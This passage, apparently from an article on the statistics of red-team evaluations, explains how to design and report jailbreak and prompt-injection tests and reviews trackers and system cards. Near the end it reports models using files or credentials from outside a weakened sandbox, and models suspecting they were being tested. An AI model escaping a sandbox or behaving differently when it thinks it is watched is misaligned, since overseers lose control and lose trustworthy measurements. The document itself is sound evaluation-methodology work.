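The model is hierarchical because it treats the attackers, goals and days as samples from wider groups and estimates how much each group varies. Suppose the standard deviation between attackers is 0.7 on the logit scale. If an average attacker succeeds on 10% of attempts at a typical goal, an attacker one standard deviation better succeeds on 18%, and an attacker one standard deviation worse succeeds on 5%.

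An attacker may also be especially good at attacking one target, and a provider may update one target but not the other. The full model therefore has terms for combinations such as attacker and target, or target and day. With only one attempt at each combination of attacker, goal and target, the tester can't distinguish an effect specific to that combination from luck. Repeating a few dozen combinations on the same day would let the tester separate the two.

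If an evaluation uses only one attacker, that attacker's effect can't be separated from the average. The measured rate then describes only that person, and no formula can produce an interval for other attackers from it. Similarly, if all testing happens on one day, the effect of the day can't be separated from the average. If each target has its own attacker, the attacker's skill can't be separated from the target's strength, so the targets can't be compared unless the attackers are known to be equally good. The FAR.AI test crossed attacks with targets, but one expert built all the hand-made attacks, so the results can't show how much another expert's would have differed.

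Five attackers give only a rough estimate of how much attackers vary. Even if luck played no part in their scores, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between attackers would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Rare successes make this worse, because two dozen successes are too few to estimate half a dozen separate standard deviations. A tester with so few successes can fit a model with fewer terms, or add a target known to be weak, which provides more successes.

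*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler version of this analysis. It applied analysis of variance, an older method for dividing up variation, and found that safety scores differed significantly between models and between subject areas. Significance shows only that a difference is unlikely to be zero, but a tester planning the next evaluation needs to know how large each source of variation is.

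### Pairing

The crossed design is most useful for comparing targets. When two targets are tested with the same attackers and goals on the same days, any effect these have equally on both targets cancels in the difference between the two rates.

Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against both versions of the chatbot. Let the true success rate have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between attackers and 5 points between days, and let the goals vary as in the earlier examples, with a variance of 0.018, or 180 squared percentage points. One attempt has a total variance of 900, so 900 − 36 − 25 − 180 = 659 is left for luck. The variance of one version's measured rate is then about

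36/5 + 25/5 + 180/100 + 659/500 = 15.3,

which gives a standard error of 3.9 points. The table shows the standard error of the difference between the versions.

| How the company tests the two versions | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Different attackers, goals and days for each | 5.5 points |
| The same for both, with 80% of their variance in common | 2.9 points |
| The same for both, with all of their variance in common | 1.6 points |

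The binomial formula gives 1.9 points in every case, so for two separate tests it makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be.

Pairing leaves the standard error of each version's own rate at 3.9 points. Nearly half of the variance comes from having only five attackers. Hiring ten attackers instead of five, and giving each half the goals, would lower the standard error to 3.4 points with no extra attempts. Doubling the number of goals would double the number of attempts and lower it only to 3.7 points.

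### Duplicate matches and AIVAT

Researchers who test poker programs have long worked on separating skill from luck. The cards alone can change the result of a single hand by hundreds of times the basic forced bet, so it can take tens of thousands of hands to detect a small difference in skill.

In a duplicate match, two programs play each deal twice and swap seats in between, so each gets the other's cards and the luck of the deal cancels out. If program A wins 50 chips with the strong hand, and program B then wins 40 with the same hand, A is 10 chips ahead over the two games. Giving two versions of a chatbot the same goals and attackers applies the same idea.

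*AIVAT* (2016), by Burch and colleagues, corrects for luck within each game. Suppose a player has a one in four chance of drawing a card that makes the position worth 80 chips, and the position is worth nothing otherwise. Before the draw, it is worth 20 chips on average. If the good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 60 from the player's final result, and if it doesn't, AIVAT adds 20. The correction averages zero, since 1/4 × 60 = 3/4 × 20, so it can't favour either player in the long run. This is true even if the estimated values are wrong, as long as the probabilities are right, though poor estimates make the correction less effective.

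AIVAT applies the same correction to the decisions of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. It also accounts for the other hands that player could have held. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains that this works because the opponents can't see the player's cards and would have acted the same way against any of those hands.

In Burch and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation fell to a third of its original value, so about a tenth of the games gave the same precision. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found a similar reduction of 68% in a million games that a small poker program played against itself. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that a version of the correction by the poker software GTO Wizard reduced variance 30-fold compared with raw duplicate results, so the paper's 5,000 hands were as informative as about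 150,000 without the correction.

Red teams can use part of the method. Suppose a company draws its 100 goals from a pool of 2,000 and has already run a cheap automated attack on the whole pool. That attack succeeded on 20% of the pool but on 24% of the 100 goals drawn, so the drawn goals were easier than average. If each extra percentage point of automated success is associated with half a point of human success, the company should subtract 2 points from the human attackers' success rate.

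The gain would be small in the crossed design, though. The choice of goals accounts for only 1.8 of the 15.3 squared points of variance, so even a perfect correction would lower the standard error from 3.9 to 3.7. Most of the remaining variance comes from people and days. AIVAT can't correct for those because it requires the probability of everything that might have happened instead, and nobody knows how likely a human attacker was to have had a different idea.

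### What a report needs

Much of the advice on reporting evaluations draws on Miller's 2024 paper on error bars, which covers ordinary tests of ability, where nobody is trying to make the model fail. A report on an adversarial evaluation also has to describe the attackers and the search that produced the attacks.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Counting rule | The same results give one rate per attempt and a higher one per goal |
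| Attempts per goal | The success rate rises with every extra attempt |
| Goals: number, origin and subjects | They determine what the rate estimates, and similar goals add little information |
| Target's settings and test dates | A filter, a reasoning setting or an update can matter more than luck |
| Attackers' experience and hours | A pass against beginners is weak evidence about experts |
| Judge's error rates | When real successes are rare, most recorded ones may be false |
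| Interval, and the variation it covers | An interval for the same attackers is too narrow for new ones |
| Threshold and stopping rule | A company that retests until it passes will eventually pass |
| Attacks tried and discarded | The best of 1,000 attacks looks stronger than it is |

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the second and fourth items can affect results. According to VentureBeat, indirect prompt injections had a 0% success rate over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a computer's graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. All four figures describe the same model, so any one of them alone would have misled most readers.

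Evaluators rarely describe in detail how their attackers prepared, but the data company Scale AI did so for an earlier leaderboard. Its red-teamers first practiced with 212 prompts on three models that were not on the leaderboard, and Scale left those prompts out of the results. Scale also warned that its red-teamers might have attacked some models more effectively because they were familiar with them.

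### A narrow pass in one paragraph

The report below is invented. It describes the new version of the chatbot in the crossed design.

> Version 4.2 passed narrowly, as attackers succeeded in 23 of 500 attempts (4.6%) and the limit, set before the test, was 25. Five outside attackers with one to six years of experience each tried the same 100 goals once, drawn at random from a list of 400. They each worked 40 hours over five days between 2 and 27 November 2026, split equally between this version and the previous one. The chatbot ran with the settings and filters that customers get. The attackers succeeded 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 times, and together they achieved 17 of the 100 goals. The 95% interval for the success rate is 2.3% to 8.9%, allowing for differences between attackers, goals and days. A judge model flagged 41 responses, and two readers confirmed 23 of them as successes. The readers found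 no successes in a random 200 of the other 459 responses, so the judge missed at most five (95% confidence). Against the previous version, the same attackers succeeded 43 times on the same goals, a rate 4.0 percentage points higher (95% interval −0.2 to 8.2). The company did not extend the test. An earlier build failed in October with 31 successes on other goals. The attackers tried 60 techniques in practice sessions, which are not included in the count, and kept 12.

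This paragraph shows that the true rate may well be above 5%, and that three missed successes would have turned the pass into a failure. The 17 goals also matter, because someone who can try five different attackers' ideas on a goal has a much higher chance of success than 4.6%.

### Two public trackers

Two organisations began publishing regular comparisons of model safety on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, states a counting rule for each, and has reports on 78 models. For help with chemical or biological weapons, the rate is the chance of a break in one attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and 2.9%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rates for prompt injection count breaks within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best prompt injection result, 2.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5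 Super VL had the worst, 94.3%. Because the rules differ, comparing Argon's 2.3% with Astra's 1.4% does not show which model is more robust.

The tracker also dates its measurements and keeps a log of changes. It reports the number of people as well as the number of attempts in its human contests. One set of totals lists 4,508 red-teamers, of whom 1,179 achieved at least one break, and 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. An "attempt" is one message from a user. If a conversation typically includes ten messages from the attacker, 2.8% per message could mean up to 28% per conversation, so the rate isn't comparable with those from studies that count conversations. The tracker's front page gives its rates without uncertainty intervals.

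Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the goals are harmful and whether they closely resemble one another. Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI developers, but it says in its launch announcement (Gray Swan, 2026) that it pays for the public evaluations itself, has full editorial control and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks, yet one of its models came last on prompt injection, which is mildly reassuring.

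The Safety Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines five tests into one score. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), four are adapted from public evaluations, and the company developed the fifth to see whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests but also rewards answering harmless ones of the same type, so a model that refused everything would not come first.

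Anyone interested in attacks needs separate rates for harmful and harmless requests, because very different models can get the same combined score. Suppose the score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 90. A model that refuses 99% and answers 72% also scores 90, but harmful requests succeed ten times as often against the first model.

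The index clearly reports that it tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models on local computers without safety filters. This is a sensible imitation of what a determined attacker would do. But it compares a closed product with its filters to an open model without any, so a gap between them doesn't show that the closed model itself had better safety training.

One component builds on Scale AI's *Fortress*, a collection of more than 1,010 expert-written prompts. *Fortress* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart and gives a panel of model judges a separate list of criteria for each prompt. Fixed prompts make it easy to give every model the same goals, but they can't adapt to a defence.

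### Two developers' system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The kinds of evidence it lists are offline tests, internal and external jailbreak testing, retests of earlier jailbreaks, and new rounds of automated attacks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%.

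Giving both models the same requests is good practice, and luck is a poor explanation for such a large gap. The number of requests still affects how precisely the evaluation measures Astra's own refusal rate. With 200 independent requests, the 95% interval would be 87% to 95%, and with 2,000 it would be 90% to 93%. If OpenAI had chosen the requests because they worked against Sol, part of the improvement would be regression to the mean.

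Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A success rate for "the model" would therefore be meaningless without the version name. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists AISI, METR and Frontier Design as outside testers.

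Anthropic also tested whether its models would break out of a sandbox (an isolated environment) that it had deliberately weakened. The test involved no human attacker, but its reporting is a useful example because it gives the number of scenarios, more than 1,800. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Readers can tell from these figures that luck could easily explain the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but not the one between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also disclosed that the new models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

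Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Equal robustness is hard to prove, because the two versions could differ even if neither failed during testing. The report should therefore state how large a difference the test could have missed.

A threshold is also easier to trust if the developer states it in advance. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's card doesn't make clear which biology test results would have triggered the next level of precautions. Without that information, readers can't tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

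Developers sometimes give the numbers readers need. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents using Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on the attack success rate. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

### Official and industry guidance

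The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most capable models to run evaluations with internal validity (the result is right for the test itself), external validity (it carries over to real use) and reproducibility (it comes out similarly when somebody repeats the test). Under the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, a developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and against whom, then collects evidence that they prevent it. Draft guidance on automated benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that evaluators quantify statistical uncertainty and share the details of their tests.

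For tests of dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends consistent procedures across models, suitable controls and baselines, and rigorous analysis. All this guidance is compatible with a crossed design, but a developer could follow most of it with one red team on one day.

How an evaluation is designed and reported matters because companies tie decisions to the results. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies commit the companies to evaluating whether their models are approaching thresholds for severe harm.

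### The cost of a better test

The crossed design takes five people 40 hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time costs $20,000, not counting the cost of writing goals and reading responses. The developer of a leading model can easily afford this, but a small company with a customer-service chatbot may not be able to. By comparison, the match that tested the poker program Libratus took four professionals 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000.

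Giving each attacker two of the five blocks cuts the work to 80 hours and can keep most of the benefits, as long as the attackers' goals overlap and everyone faces both targets. Automated attacks can cover every combination, so the human attackers can spend their hours on goals where the automated attacks fail. Estimating the spread between attackers and between days takes at least two of each, and with only two the estimates would be very rough.

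A one-off check on whether a chatbot can fail doesn't require any of this. One expert working freely will probably find more flaws than five people following a timetable, because the expert can pursue any weakness they discover. A company that can afford both should let its experts explore first, then use the crossed design to measure how often the attacks work.

### Whether detailed reports help attackers

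Most items in the table are statistics, and an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a judge has a 2% false-positive rate, or that the testers fixed the number of attempts in advance. Developers who worry that a detailed report will help attackers have a strong objection to publishing the attacks themselves, because anyone can copy a working prompt. The Government Accountability Office had good reason to withhold its prompts.

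Some statistics, such as a rate for each model and subject, help attackers. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) warns that a user refused by one model can move to another, and the leaderboard shows which one to try. However, finding a universal jailbreak on the weakest model cost only about $58 in that test. A serious attacker could find that weakness without the report, but a customer choosing between models probably couldn't.

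The Government Accountability Office also withheld which chatbot produced which plan. This spares the companies a comparison that the design couldn't support, but it means customers can't act on the result. When a test can support a comparison, a better compromise is to give the developers time to fix the flaws, then name the models and publish the statistics. The tester can show the goals and successful attacks to an independent reviewer, who can check that the successes were real and that the published count includes the failures.
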